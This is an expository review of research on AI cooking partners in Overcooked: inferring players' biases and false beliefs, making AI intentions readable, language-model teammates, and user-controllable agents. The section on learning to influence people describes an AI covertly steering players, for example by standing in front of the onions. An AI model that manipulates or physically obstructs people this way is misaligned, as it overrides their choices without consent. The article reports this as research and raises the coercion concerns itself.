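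The researchers tested both versions on randomly generated grids with 12 kinds of simulated people. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the chance of slipping. Half also had random noise in their choices. A neural network learned how each kind of person turned rewards into actions, and the AI then used it to infer rewards from behaviour. The researchers scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

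| How the AI modelled the simulated people | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that they were optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned their bias from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned their bias, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Learned their bias with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning a person's bias worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but only with an assumption that ruled out absurd explanations of the person's behavior. Without such an assumption, the inferred rewards were almost useless.

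Shah and colleagues were more pessimistic than this table suggests, because their neural network planned imprecisely. With optimal simulated people, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, but their full results show that whether it did depended on noise. The exact planner also did better with all five kinds of biased people whose choices weren't noisy. With noisy people, it averaged well below the learned models and sometimes recovered less than 10% of the reward.

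*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) improved on the network. It dropped the model of the person's planning and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards. This network scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In theory, with enough data, it makes the best possible guess, provided people behave the same way in use as in training. For Overcooked, the training examples might be recordings of some players who are paid extra for tomato soup and others who have been given the wrong prices. But the network still couldn't distinguish players who act identically, so after ten tomato trips its guess could only reflect how common each kind of player was in the training data.

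### Estimating several causes at once

Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, estimated a person's reward, depth of reasoning and attitude to risk together. In their task, which isn't Overcooked, two simulated agents cross a small room to separate doors. Each agent has its own reward map and loses reward if they collide.

Depth of reasoning again comes in levels. A level-1 agent pushes ahead because it expects the other to give way, while a level-2 agent is more cautious because it expects the other to push ahead. Two level-1 agents can collide even though neither wants to, because each falsely believes the other will give way.

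The agents also misjudge probabilities in the way described by cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of how people deal with risk. A number $\gamma$ sets how distorted a probability $p$ becomes:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\big(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

At the value used in the experiments, 0.5, an agent treats a 90% chance as about 59% and a 10% chance as about 20%. An agent that is 90% sure the other will yield may therefore hold back from taking a route, which could look like a dislike of that route.

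The method searches for the rewards and the value of $\gamma$ that make the recorded moves most probable. After each move in a recording, it also updates the probability of each reasoning level, much as Bayesian Delegation does for subtasks.

Using 100 recorded pairs of paths, Tian and colleagues correctly identified one agent's reasoning level in 86% of cases and the other's in 92%. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true rewards, compared with 0.54 for a method that ignored both reasoning level and risk.

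These results are good, but the test favoured the method because the researchers generated the recordings with the same model they used to interpret them. The assumed kinds of bias were therefore exactly right. A real player might be tired or attached to one door, and the model could represent that only as a difference in reward, reasoning depth or attitude to risk.

### Is it enough to predict what she will do?

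If the AI's only objective is a high score, it may not need to infer why the player fetches tomatoes. The return depends on her policy, so two players with the same policy have the same best response, whatever their reasons. Yu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 uses this to show that an AI could train with partners whose hidden rewards are invented and still do almost as well as possible with real people, if those partners behaved enough like the real people. Their agent scored well with a scripted tomato player that had neither tastes nor beliefs. Zhang and colleagues' agent also predicts what its partner will do without representing the partner's reasons.

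A model can predict a person's actions well and still infer the wrong preferences. In Shah and colleagues' tests with optimal simulated people, the version with no starting point predicted actions best. It was right 72.4% of the time even after the researchers moved the walls, compared with 63.6% for the next best version. Yet the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Its planner and rewards had presumably adapted to each other, so they worked only as a pair.

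Prediction also becomes unreliable when conditions change in a way the AI hasn't seen before. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss Denmark's tax on new cars, which had always been high. Past sales were therefore little help in predicting what would happen if the government cut it, and economists had to estimate what buyers wanted. An AI has the same problem if it has never seen the kitchen's prices displayed. If it had seen many players react to the display, it could predict how often they switch without identifying the cause.

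Suppose the AI can choose whether to display the prices. If it does, the pair makes one fewer soup and loses 20 points, but if the player then switches to onions, they make two extra soups and gain 40. Displaying the prices therefore gains the pair 20 points overall if she has a false belief and loses them 20 if she likes tomatoes. The AI predicts a 90% chance that she will fetch a tomato on her next trip under either explanation, so that prediction can't help it decide.

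The cause also matters if the AI is supposed to help the player get what she wants and not just score points. Tomato soup is worth the extra walk to someone who likes making it, but not to someone who makes it only because she wrongly thinks it earns more points.

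## How can a partner detect a person's false beliefs?

A player can be wrong about the state of the kitchen, such as what is in a pot, or about the AI, such as which pot it is heading for. To estimate what the player knows about the kitchen, the AI can record what the player has been able to see. Kolb and Feigh tested this in Overcooked by using the record to answer questions about the kitchen and comparing those answers with the players' own. Agreement averaged only 55% to 75%. To estimate what the player thinks the AI is doing, the AI has to work out how its own movements look to the player. An AI trained with this in mind coordinated better with people than the AIs it was compared with, though in a simpler game than Overcooked.

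### Keeping a record of what she has seen

In Kolb and Feigh's game, the player sees a half-circle extending four squares from her chef. She also knows the floor plan and the positions of the pot, serving counter and other chef, even when they are outside her view.

The AI chef, which the researchers call the robot, keeps two records. At each timestep, the system takes the full state of the kitchen, $O_t$, and removes everything outside the robot's field of view, $R^{\text{robot}}$. What is left updates the robot's own record. The system then removes everything in that record that lies outside the player's field of view, $R^{\text{user}}$, and uses the rest to update a second record, of what the player should know. With $\Phi$ for the filter and $\mathcal{B}$ for the update, the two steps are

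$$\beta^{\text{robot}}_t = \mathcal{B}\big(\Phi(O_t, R^{\text{robot}}),\, \beta^{\text{robot}}_{t-1}\big), \qquad \beta^{\text{pred}}_t = \mathcal{B}\big(\Phi(\beta^{\text{robot}}_t, R^{\text{user}}),\, \beta^{\text{pred}}_{t-1}\big)$$

Suppose an onion is on the left counter, and the robot moves it while the player is turned away. The robot's record of the kitchen now has the onion in its new place, but its record of the player's beliefs still has it on the left counter, because she didn't see it move. By comparing the two records, the robot could detect her false belief and respond to it.

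Each record is a graph. Its nodes are objects, with their locations and properties, and its links join objects that a player could use together at that moment. Objects that go out of view are hard to track. When new observations come in, the system first matches the objects that haven't moved. It then matches each remaining object to the nearest remembered one of the same type. Finally, it looks for ingredients that have turned into something else. For example, if a soup of two tomatoes and an onion appears, two remembered tomatoes and an onion must be gone.

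The robot derives its estimate of the player's beliefs from its own record, so anything it misses also causes errors in that estimate. In one scene, the player put a plate on a counter outside the robot's view. The robot's record still showed her holding the plate, and so did its estimate of her beliefs, even though she knew she had put it down.

### Comparing the record with players' answers

To find out what players knew, Kolb and Feigh paused the 90-second games every 30 seconds and asked two multiple-choice questions. Some questions were about the kitchen, such as where the nearest tomato was, while others needed reasoning, such as how many more soups the pair could make. The researchers later replayed the games, answered the same questions from the estimated record of the player's knowledge, and compared those answers with the player's. A near miss on a location earned half a point.

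The study recruited 42 people and kept 30, excluding those who had answered no question correctly or had failed to cook a soup. This is a reasonable way to exclude people who ignored the task, but it may also have removed some of the most confused players, whom a detector of false beliefs should be able to spot.

The average of 55% to 75% is for a robot that could see the whole kitchen. The players' answers matched the truth about as often as they matched the record, so an AI that assumed players knew everything would have predicted their answers almost as well. Kolb and Feigh explain that players soon saw most of the changes that affected the questions. The restricted view therefore caused few false beliefs, and most of the players' wrong answers must have had some other cause.

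This also makes another result less impressive. The researchers tried 14 settings for the robot's field of view and found no significant drop in accuracy when it saw less (p > 0.1 in every comparison). They credit their object-tracking method, but if few of the players' errors depended on what they had been able to see, limiting the robot's view would have had little effect on its accuracy anyway. With 30 participants, the study could also have missed a modest drop.

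Kolb and Feigh compared two ways of answering questions from the record. One used handwritten rules, and the other gave the record to GPT-4 and asked which answer the player would choose. GPT-4 scored higher when the robot could see everything, but the difference wasn't significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.09). When the robot could see only four squares in each direction, the two scored almost the same. A language model is useful even if it only matches the rules' score, because it can answer questions that nobody has written rules for.

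### Seeing isn't knowing

A partner that relies on the record assumes that a player knows everything that has been in her view. But she may miss an onion going into the pot in front of her because she is watching her partner, or she may notice it and forget. If she notices 80% of the changes in her view and remembers 70% of those until she needs them, she knows only 56% of the changes.

Her actions could help fill the gap. Suppose a pot has just filled up within her view, and the AI gives a probability of 0.56 that she knows it is full. She then carries an onion straight to it. Say a player who knew the pot was full would do this 5% of the time, and one who didn't would do it 60% of the time. The probability that she knows becomes

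$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.56}{0.05 \times 0.56 + 0.60 \times 0.44} \approx 0.10$$

In this case, one trip is strong evidence of a false belief if the AI already knows that she wants to make soup. Otherwise, the trip could also reflect an odd preference. Kolb and Feigh's method does not make this inference, because it updates its record of her beliefs only from what she could see.

The estimates also did not influence the robot, which followed a fixed routine for making soup. The researchers computed the estimates from recordings after the games. So the study tests whether an AI can tell what a player knows, but not whether this ability would help the pair cook more soup.

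### A planner that acts on the estimate

In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) use estimates of a person's beliefs to guide a robot as the two cook pasta in a simulated kitchen. The robot adds salt to the pot and turns on the stove. The person fetches the pasta, which may be in the next room, and pours it in once the robot has done both jobs.

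If a person leaves the kitchen while a robot is cooking, she can see when she returns that the stove is on, but not whether there is salt in the water. Favier and colleagues call the first fact observable and the second inferrable, meaning that she can know it only if she watched the robot add the salt or someone tells her. A record of her beliefs based only on what is now in view would miss this difference. If no one tells her, she might wait forever for the robot to add salt that is already in the pot.

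The planner simulates how the task could unfold and checks whether a false belief would change what the person can do next or what her action would achieve. If it would, the planner searches for the smallest set of facts the robot needs to tell her. The robot leaves other false beliefs uncorrected so that it doesn't talk more than it has to.

Favier and colleagues tested the planner on this task and another in which the pair fill and send boxes. Each task had 512 starting situations, and in 448 of them the person and robot began with different beliefs. An older planner, which assumed that everyone always knew what had happened, found a workable plan about 22% of the time. The new planner always found one, and about 62% of its plans included the robot telling the person something.

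No people took part, though. The planner also assumes that a person notices everything observable in the room she is in, so it has the same weakness as Kolb and Feigh's record. An inattentive cook could stand beside the robot while it salted the water and still not know that the water was salted.

### What does she think the AI is doing?

A player who knows what is in every pot can still be wrong about her AI partner's plans. This kind of false belief is easier to check in one respect, because the AI knows its own goal and only has to estimate which goal she would infer from its movements.

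*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) starts from level-k reasoning, which Tian and colleagues also used. Here a level-0 player ignores her partner, and a level-1 player infers a level-0 partner's goal.

The usual version of the theory assumes that a level-0 player acts optimally, but people often don't. In the researchers' main game, a model that always took the shortest path predicted only 45% of people's moves, while a behaviour clone predicted 79%. So they used the clone as a "behavioural" level-0 player. A behavioural level-1 player then interprets the AI's movements as if they came from an ordinary, imperfect person. Her belief that the AI has goal $g$ is

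$$B(g \mid \text{history}) \propto \lambda(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

Here $\lambda(g)$ is what she believed before the AI moved, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$ is the probability that the clone would make move $a_i$ if it had goal $g$.

Suppose an AI chef could be heading for the left or right pot, and a player starts out thinking the two are equally likely. The chef takes two steps, each of which a typical person would take with probability 0.6 if heading for the left pot and 0.3 if heading for the right. If the player assumes the chef moves like a typical person, the left pot is now four times as likely as the right, so she should be 80% sure the chef is going left. If the chef is actually going right, it can predict that she will be wrong and may walk into its path.

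This model had only modest success at predicting what people believe. In one test, 200 people watched an agent move around a small grid and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. The researchers compared their guesses with three predictions:

| How the researchers predicted people's guesses | Share of guesses predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Standard level-1 model, which treats the agent as optimal | 49.8% |
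| Behavioural level-1 model, which treats it as a typical person | 57.6% |
| Assuming that people always guess the true goal | 59.4% |

The behavioural model beat the standard one, which did no better than chance. But assuming that everybody guessed correctly worked slightly better than either model. This is a serious weakness in a detector of false beliefs, because it is meant to identify the cases in which people guess wrong.

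### Making the AI easier to read

The same model worked better as a way to prevent misunderstandings. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues trained an AI in self-play and gave it a bonus for moves from which the belief model would infer its true goal. The bonus depended on the logarithm of a probability from that model, so moves that pointed clearly to the goal earned more. For example, an AI heading for the left pot might have two equally short routes, one of which passes the right pot. The bonus gives it a reason to take the other route.

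The researchers tested this in a larger grid. They showed 300 people four to eight moves at a time and asked them to pick each player's goal from two options. The participants were right only 55% to 60% of the time when the AI took the shortest path or copied typical human play. They did better with both versions of the AI that were trained to be readable, and best with the one that had used the behavioural model.

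The researchers then tested whether an AI that took human beliefs into account would also be a better partner. In the main game, a person and an AI move around an eight-by-eight grid and can't talk. Each has two possible goals, a star and a triangle, and they score only if both reach the same shape without colliding. The problem is much like agreeing on a direction in Coordination Ring, though the game involves no cooking.

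The new AI, Belief-AI, trained with a simulated person who infers its goal and responds. In simulation, this training helped only when the partner behaved that way. With such a partner, Belief-AI scored 0.77 and an AI trained with the plain behaviour clone scored 0.66. With a partner who ignored what the AI was doing, Belief-AI scored 0.58 and the clone-trained AI scored 0.63.

Accounting for people's beliefs apparently helped the AI cooperate in this game. Four hundred people each played 30 games with one of five AI partners, and those with Belief-AI had the highest average score. They scored significantly higher than those with the clone-trained AI (p < 0.0001), whose scores didn't differ significantly from those with fictitious co-play. Accounting for beliefs also made people's moves easier to predict. A behaviour clone predicted 73% of moves when it used the belief model to infer the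 person's goal, compared with 61% when the goal was chosen at random.

In one layout, Belief-AI signaled its goal by first moving up, towards the star, and 10 of the 12 people playing with it also went to the star. An AI trained in self-play moved down, which didn't make its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the same shape as the AI. The researchers chose this layout to show a large difference. In another layout they describe, most of the AIs waited for the person to commit to a goal, and Belief-AI did about as well as the self-play AI.

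Belief-AI learned how people generally interpret its moves, but it has no separate way to detect whether a particular player has misread them. Its model doesn't fit a player who never looks at her partner, or who expects Belief-AI to behave like the last AI she played with. The simulations suggest that with such a player, it would do worse than an AI that doesn't model her beliefs at all.

### Language models that guess a partner's plans

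Several newer AI partners use language models to infer a teammate's intentions, often writing them out in words. *ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a language model a written description of the kitchen and the rules. The model analyses the scene, infers what its teammate intends, and chooses a skill, such as putting an onion in a pot. A separate controller turns that skill into individual moves. The system then compares the inferred intention with what the teammate does and corrects the stored inference if it was wrong.

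ProAgent, developed by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, has a "belief correction" step that corrects the AI's own beliefs about its teammate. The step would correct the AI if it wrongly expected a player to fetch a dish, but it would not correct a player who wrongly thought the soup was ready. The researchers report that, when paired with human proxies, ProAgent scored over 10% more on average than the best previous method.

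Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a similar idea with real people. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and it is "mutual" when each partner does this for the other. Their AI chef used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, and made burgers with a person in a ring-shaped kitchen based on Counter Circuit. Every 75 timesteps, the model used the game's history to write a short summary of the person's habits and how the AI should adapt. One summary described a player who took the most urgent orders first and prepared bread early. Because a language model is too slow to choose every move, fixed rules controlled the chef, and the model changed the chef's priorities when necessary.

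Eighty people took part, and the researchers kept the data from 68. Each played three games with the AI that wrote these summaries and three with a version that didn't. They were split into four groups according to who could send messages. The researchers used each person's best score with each version, and these are the averages:

| Who could send messages | AI without summaries | AI with summaries |
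|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the AI | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The summaries made no significant difference to the score in any group. They had seemed to help in an earlier test with a scripted partner, where the average rose from 115.5 to 136 over ten games. Unlike a scripted partner, people may adapt to make up for the AI's failings, as Carroll and colleagues' participants did by giving way. Taking each person's best score also hides the games that went badly, where misunderstandings would probably do the most damage.

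People felt that the AI with summaries understood them better, although the effect was small (Cohen's d of 0.34, about a third of a standard deviation). They tended to judge this by whether the AI did jobs that complemented theirs instead of repeating them, which an AI can do without knowing anything about a player's false beliefs. The researchers told the model to consider which orders a player preferred and which jobs she did first, but not what she might have got wrong. Both players could also see the whole kitchen, so the AI had few hidden facts to keep track of.

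More recent projects give language models other kinds of evidence about their teammates. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) prompts AI cooks to check each other's recent actions for repeated patterns, stalls and detours, while *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) lets agents state their intentions in messages.

### Knowing the plan but not acting on it

An AI can also guess correctly what its partner is doing and still fail to adjust. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, call this the belief-action gap. Their agent keeps a probability for each skill its partner might be using, such as chopping or plating, and updates it from her moves, much as Bayesian Delegation does. The agent gives a higher starting probability to skills she has used often, so its estimates also reflect some of her habits within a game.

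A language model chooses the agent's own skill. The agent normally finishes what it has started, but it stops and gets a new plan from the language model if its partner does something improbable under its current estimate. It does this only if the estimate was stable and confident beforehand, so that one odd step doesn't make it abandon its task. For example, the agent may be going to chop an ingredient because it infers that its partner is washing plates. If the partner walks to the chopping board instead, the agent can switch to another job.

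In an open kitchen, Goel and colleagues' agent identified its partner's skill 79% of the time, about as often as ProAgent (78%). But when its estimate was correct, it chose or continued an unsuitable skill in 20% of decisions, compared with 41% for ProAgent. The two chefs also did the same job half as often as they did with ProAgent. With GPT-4o as the planner for both agents, Goel and colleagues' agent outscored ProAgent in eight of nine combinations of kitchen and partner group.

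Telling the language model what the partner was probably doing helped less than using that estimate to decide when to interrupt. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the agent averaged 1,190 points with the information alone, 1,405 with the interruptions alone and 1,533 with both, compared with 1,080 with neither. It needed about two interruptions per game, while agents that replanned on a timer or after certain events needed 43 to 169 to get similar scores.

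Using a newer language model, GPT-5.2, did not consistently improve the agent. The better of two reinforcement-learning agents (one of them GAMMA) outscored both versions of the language-model agent in seven of the nine settings, sometimes narrowly. All the partners in these tests were simulated, and they differed in which jobs they preferred, not in what they knew.

Goel and colleagues' agent also assumes that its partner would carry out each skill roughly as it would. If a player carries an onion to a full pot because she thinks the pot has room, her action might well differ from the agent's prediction. But the agent can explain her action only as part of some skill, so it can infer only that she has switched to a different job.

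## Should a partner accommodate errors or correct them?

An AI chef that suspects an error can work around it or try to change what the person does. Working around it is safer if the AI may have misread the person, but it doesn't correct a real mistake. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) trained an AI that silently steered people by leaving a plate beside them or standing between them and the onions, and their scores rose. But the researchers had withheld information from the players, so the AI never had to work out whether they were wrong. A later study found that people preferred a partner whose behaviour they could set themselves.

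### Five possible responses

Suppose soup made only from tomatoes is worth 40 points instead of 20. The AI has this information, but the player keeps fetching onions. She may not know about the bonus, or she may know about it but dislike tomatoes.

| What the AI does | If she doesn't know about the bonus | If she knows but dislikes tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Works around her by making tomato soup in another pot | The pair earns some of the bonus, but she goes on making onion soup | She cooks what she likes, and almost nothing is lost |
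| Makes the better choice easier by leaving a tomato near her | She may use it, perhaps without learning why it paid more | She ignores it, and the AI has wasted a few steps and a counter |
| Blocks the worse choice by standing in front of the onions | She will probably switch | She can't cook what she wants, and the AI isn't cooking either |
| Tells her about the bonus | She can switch at once, and will still know next time | She hears something she already knew |
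| Asks her which soup pays more | The AI finds the false belief, but still has to correct it | The AI learns that the bonus isn't news to her |

The AI should be much surer of itself before blocking her than before leaving her a tomato. Say that leaving the tomato takes 2 points' worth of the AI's time. Half the time, it gets an uninformed player to make one tomato soup instead of an onion soup, a gain of 20 points. Blocking takes 8 points' worth of time and works on 90% of uninformed players, but a player who dislikes tomatoes gives up on a soup worth 20 points. If $p$ is the probability that she is uninformed, the expected gains are

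$$\text{leave a tomato: } 10p - 2, \qquad \text{block: } 18p - 20(1-p) - 8 = 38p - 28$$

Leaving a tomato is worthwhile once $p$ is above 0.2, but blocking is the better choice only above about 0.93. These numbers are invented and based only on points. Including how much she minds being blocked would raise the second threshold.

An AI that can talk has to decide when advice is worth an interruption. *Socratic* (2025) presents an AI coach that watches a human team and infers what each member intends to do. If their plans seem likely to produce poor results, the coach weighs the benefits of stepping in against the drawbacks, allowing for the chance that people will ignore the advice.

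People may also follow wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with help from AI systems, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI suggestions. Switching to an AI answer usually corrected a mistake, but some teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

### Joining fragments of recorded play

Hong and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings. Their AI did not practise with people or a simulated person before its tests.

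The researchers recorded pairs of people in two layouts, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. For each layout, they collected 20 games of 1,200 timesteps under the normal rules. They added five games in which one player, without her partner's knowledge, also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. The extra reward made play more varied and less efficient. The researchers then rescored the recordings to match the test rules.

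The AI learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, meaning the total reward it can expect afterwards. It does this by working backwards from one situation to the one before:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is the AI's next action. The human partner's moves help determine $s'$, so the values come to reflect how people tend to respond.

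Suppose some recordings show a player putting a plate on a counter, and others show a player picking up a nearby plate, filling it and delivering the soup. No recording shows a player using a plate their partner put down. Suppose also that a person with a plate nearby has a 50% chance of delivering a soup 10 timesteps later, which earns 40 points, and otherwise earns nothing. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, having a plate near the person is worth $0.5 \times 40 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 18$ points. Putting a plate there creates that situation, so it is also worth about 18 points, even though it never led to a delivery in the recordings. A behaviour clone would put plates there only as often as the recorded players did.

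The AI can't try an action out, so it may badly overestimate one that the recordings hardly cover. Hong and colleagues therefore used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right)$$

The first term penalises high values for any action, and the second offsets this penalty for actions that people took. An action can then keep a high value only if the recordings support it.

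Ten people tested the AI, playing 30 games of 400 timesteps for each layout and method. The games included the standard version and two versions with a changed reward. A soup was worth double in Asymmetric Advantages if the human player delivered it, and in Forced Coordination if it contained only tomatoes.

The AI outscored both an ordinary behaviour clone and a clone of the ten best recorded games, in the standard game and the changed ones. According to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, it averaged 220 points in the delivery version, about 50% more than the best alternative, and 165 in the tomato version, about twice the best alternative's score.

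In one game, the AI left a plate near the person and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The person dropped the onion she was carrying, plated the finished soup and was well placed to deliver it. The researchers found no recording in which one player passed another a plate this way. However, they had paid some of the recorded players to put ingredients on counters, so the recordings may have contained more useful pieces of behavior than ordinary play would.

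An AI could also raise the score by cooking better itself, without influencing its partner. Testing it with a scripted partner that cannot be influenced controls for this, because any advantage that depends on steering should disappear. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist who was not involved in the work, told Science News that he wished the researchers had better documented how their method changed people's behaviour.

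### Blocking the onions only while she wants them

Leaving a plate by a finished soup is useful whatever the person is doing, but blocking the onions helps only while the person is heading for them. Once the person turns to the tomatoes, the AI should get back to work. Hong and colleagues therefore built a second version that estimates the person's current strategy.

One network, the encoder $f$, reads the last four states of the game, $h$, and summarises the strategy in eight numbers, $z$. Another, the decoder $d$, has to predict the person's action $\tilde{a}$ from $z$ alone. The two train together to maximise

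$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(\tilde{a} \mid z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\big]$$

Here $p_0$ is the estimate from the previous timestep, so the second term discourages sudden jumps in the inferred strategy. The AI then chooses its actions using both $z$ and the state of the kitchen.

For this version, the researchers recorded 20 human-human games in each of two layouts where players can get in each other's way, Counter Circuit and a more open form of Asymmetric Advantages. All-tomato soup was worth double. Only one player knew this, though the other was aware that she was missing some information. The informed players tried various ways to influence their partners, so this time the recordings contained examples of steering.

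The same ten people tested the new AI, again with 30 games per layout and method. It scored highest, ahead of a version that used the same recent history but did not learn a separate summary of the person's strategy. Both did much better than the original method, which used only the current state. Memory had made no difference in Laidlaw and Dragan's tests, but their AI had no recordings of how people respond to steering.

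In the example, the AI blocks the person's way to the onions until she seems to be going for tomatoes, then returns to its own task. Four states are enough to show which way she is walking, but they give very little evidence about whether she has a habit and none about why.

The AI didn't need to know why people made the error, because Hong and colleagues had created it themselves. The AI had trained on the changed reward, but the people in the tests had not heard about it, so every player began with a known false belief about the task. The researchers chose this design because people usually play the standard game sensibly and leave little to correct. The AI would use the same tactics on someone who knew about the bonus but disliked tomatoes, and it might keep blocking her if she kept returning to the onions.

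### Steering towards the wrong goal

Hong and colleagues note that an AI's influence can help or harm people. An AI that knows something the person doesn't can coach them, but one that is wrong about the world, or about what people value, can make them do worse. If the tomato bonus ended and the AI didn't know, it would keep blocking the onions, and the better it was at steering the person, the more time the pair would waste.

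The researchers compare this to recommender systems, which steer people towards the wrong objective and make them lose hours to social media. They say a crucial next step is to make the AI properly account for its own uncertainty. Their kitchen agent treats its goal as certain because the reward is fixed before training.

People may not want an AI to steer them, even when it has the right goal. Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 Overcooked-AI paper, told Science News that blocking a chef's path could be seen as coercion. He pointed out that people have no way to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept. For example, someone might welcome an AI arguing for a strategy but not forcing one on them.

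*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, proposes that a robot may influence people if this helps them pursue their own goals, if the influence is open, and if they know enough to refuse it. A player can easily ignore a plate the AI leaves on the counter, but can't easily get past an AI chef standing in front of the onions. Neither action is very open, because the player has to guess what the AI intends. The AI also can't tell whether it is helping the player pursue her goals unless it knows what they are, and her play alone may not reveal them.

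Steering is harder to judge when the AI has more than one human teammate. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) presents another framework for steering teammates in Overcooked, and its user study includes teams of two people and one AI. In such a team, an AI that stands in front of the onions could correct one person while obstructing another who was right to want them.

### Letting the person set the AI's behaviour

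McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, gave the person the controls instead. They trained one AI to behave in many different ways depending on a list of weights $\omega$, which it could see during the game:

$$r' = R + \sum_k \psi_k(s, a \mid \omega_k)$$

Here $R$ is the shared reward of 1 for each delivery. Each $\psi_k$ adds $\omega_k$ to the AI's private reward when it delivers a dish, puts an onion in a pot or plates a soup. The weights changed randomly between training games. Hidden-utility self-play also uses random rewards for events, but it does so to create odd training partners. In this method, the weights became settings that a person could change: −1 for "discourage", 0 for "neutral" and 1 for "encourage".

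The researchers first checked that the AI was a competent partner with all its weights at zero. In a study with 59 people, it scored higher than a self-play agent on four of the five original layouts, and most participants preferred it on those four. The exception was Forced Coordination, where all three rewarded jobs belong to one side of the kitchen, so varying the weights gave the AI little useful practice for the other side.

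In the main experiment, 116 people each played on two layouts and earned a bonus for every dish delivered. They played three rounds per layout with each of three versions of the AI. With one version, they chose whether to encourage or discourage delivering dishes and putting onions in pots; with another, they could see these settings but not change them; and with the third, the settings were hidden. They then chose a partner for a tenth round.

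Most participants chose the AI whose settings they could control. They also rated it as more effective and more enjoyable than the other two, even after differences in score were accounted for. Compared with hidden settings, control raised both ratings by about as much as one extra delivered dish. Seeing the settings made the AI feel more predictable, but being able to change them did not increase this effect. People gave lower ratings when they thought the AI had departed from its settings, especially when they had chosen those settings themselves.

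In three layouts, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people value a predictable partner over a higher score. But participants had only three rounds to try up to nine combinations, so some may not have known which scored best, and their choices could be mistakes rather than preferences.

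Settings like these let a person say what she wants without the AI having to infer it, but they don't correct her if she is wrong. A player who had never heard of the tomato bonus might well tell the AI to put more onions in the pots.

### When the person adapts too

A person's habits are partly a response to her partner. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports an Overcooked study in which people playing with an AI seemed more inclined to deliver dishes than to put onions in pots, with no visible change in the team's performance. An AI might infer that a player habitually neglects the pots, when she may have left them alone because the AI was already filling them.

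A fixed model of error assumes that the player's policy $\pi_H(a \mid s)$ stays the same when the AI changes its own behaviour. Suppose a human player and an AI keep meeting head-on in Coordination Ring. The AI observes that the player always goes clockwise, so it switches to clockwise too. If the player switches direction at the same moment to avoid another collision, they collide again, because each has responded sensibly to what the other was doing before.

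*NestRL* trains an AI for this situation in stages. In its main kitchen, a pair has 40 timesteps to make any one of three salads, each of which needs an ingredient from each player. All three salads earn the same reward, so choosing one is a convention and never an error. The researchers start with level-0 players, each of which always makes one particular salad. Level-1 players train with these and learn to follow whichever salad their partner chooses. The researchers then freeze several level-1 players and train a level-2 AI with them.

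Partners trained only with fixed players learn to wait and see what the other player does, which fails when the other player is also waiting. Five existing methods for adapting to a partner succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed players, but only 35% to 56% of the time with adaptive players they hadn't met. Retraining the same methods with adaptive players raised their success rates to between 68% and 92%. The *NestRL* agent reached 82% and learned to take the lead, committing to a salad before its partner in 80% of games.

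Taking the lead is riskier with a partner who can't follow. In a second kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two, and the AI didn't know which. The *NestRL* agent learned to find out by picking up an ingredient and watching how the partner reacted. Partners picked up an ingredient they could use after a median of 12 timesteps if the AI's choice suited them and 29 if it didn't. The AI can still put the ingredient down if the partner can't use it.

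The agent succeeded 77% of the time in this kitchen, compared with 28% to 41% for the existing methods with their original training. Its first choice of ingredient suited the partner 87% of the time, probably in part because it played five games in a row with each partner and could remember the earlier ones. But it seldom recovered when its first choice was bad. It switched to a suitable ingredient in 61% of those games, and succeeded in only 21% of the games where it switched.

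The researchers also tested ProAgent with GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent language model. ProAgent did better than the *NestRL* agent when its partner could make every salad (89%), but much worse when the partner could make only some (33%). In the harder kitchen, its success rate rose from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth, so it was slowly learning what the partner could do.

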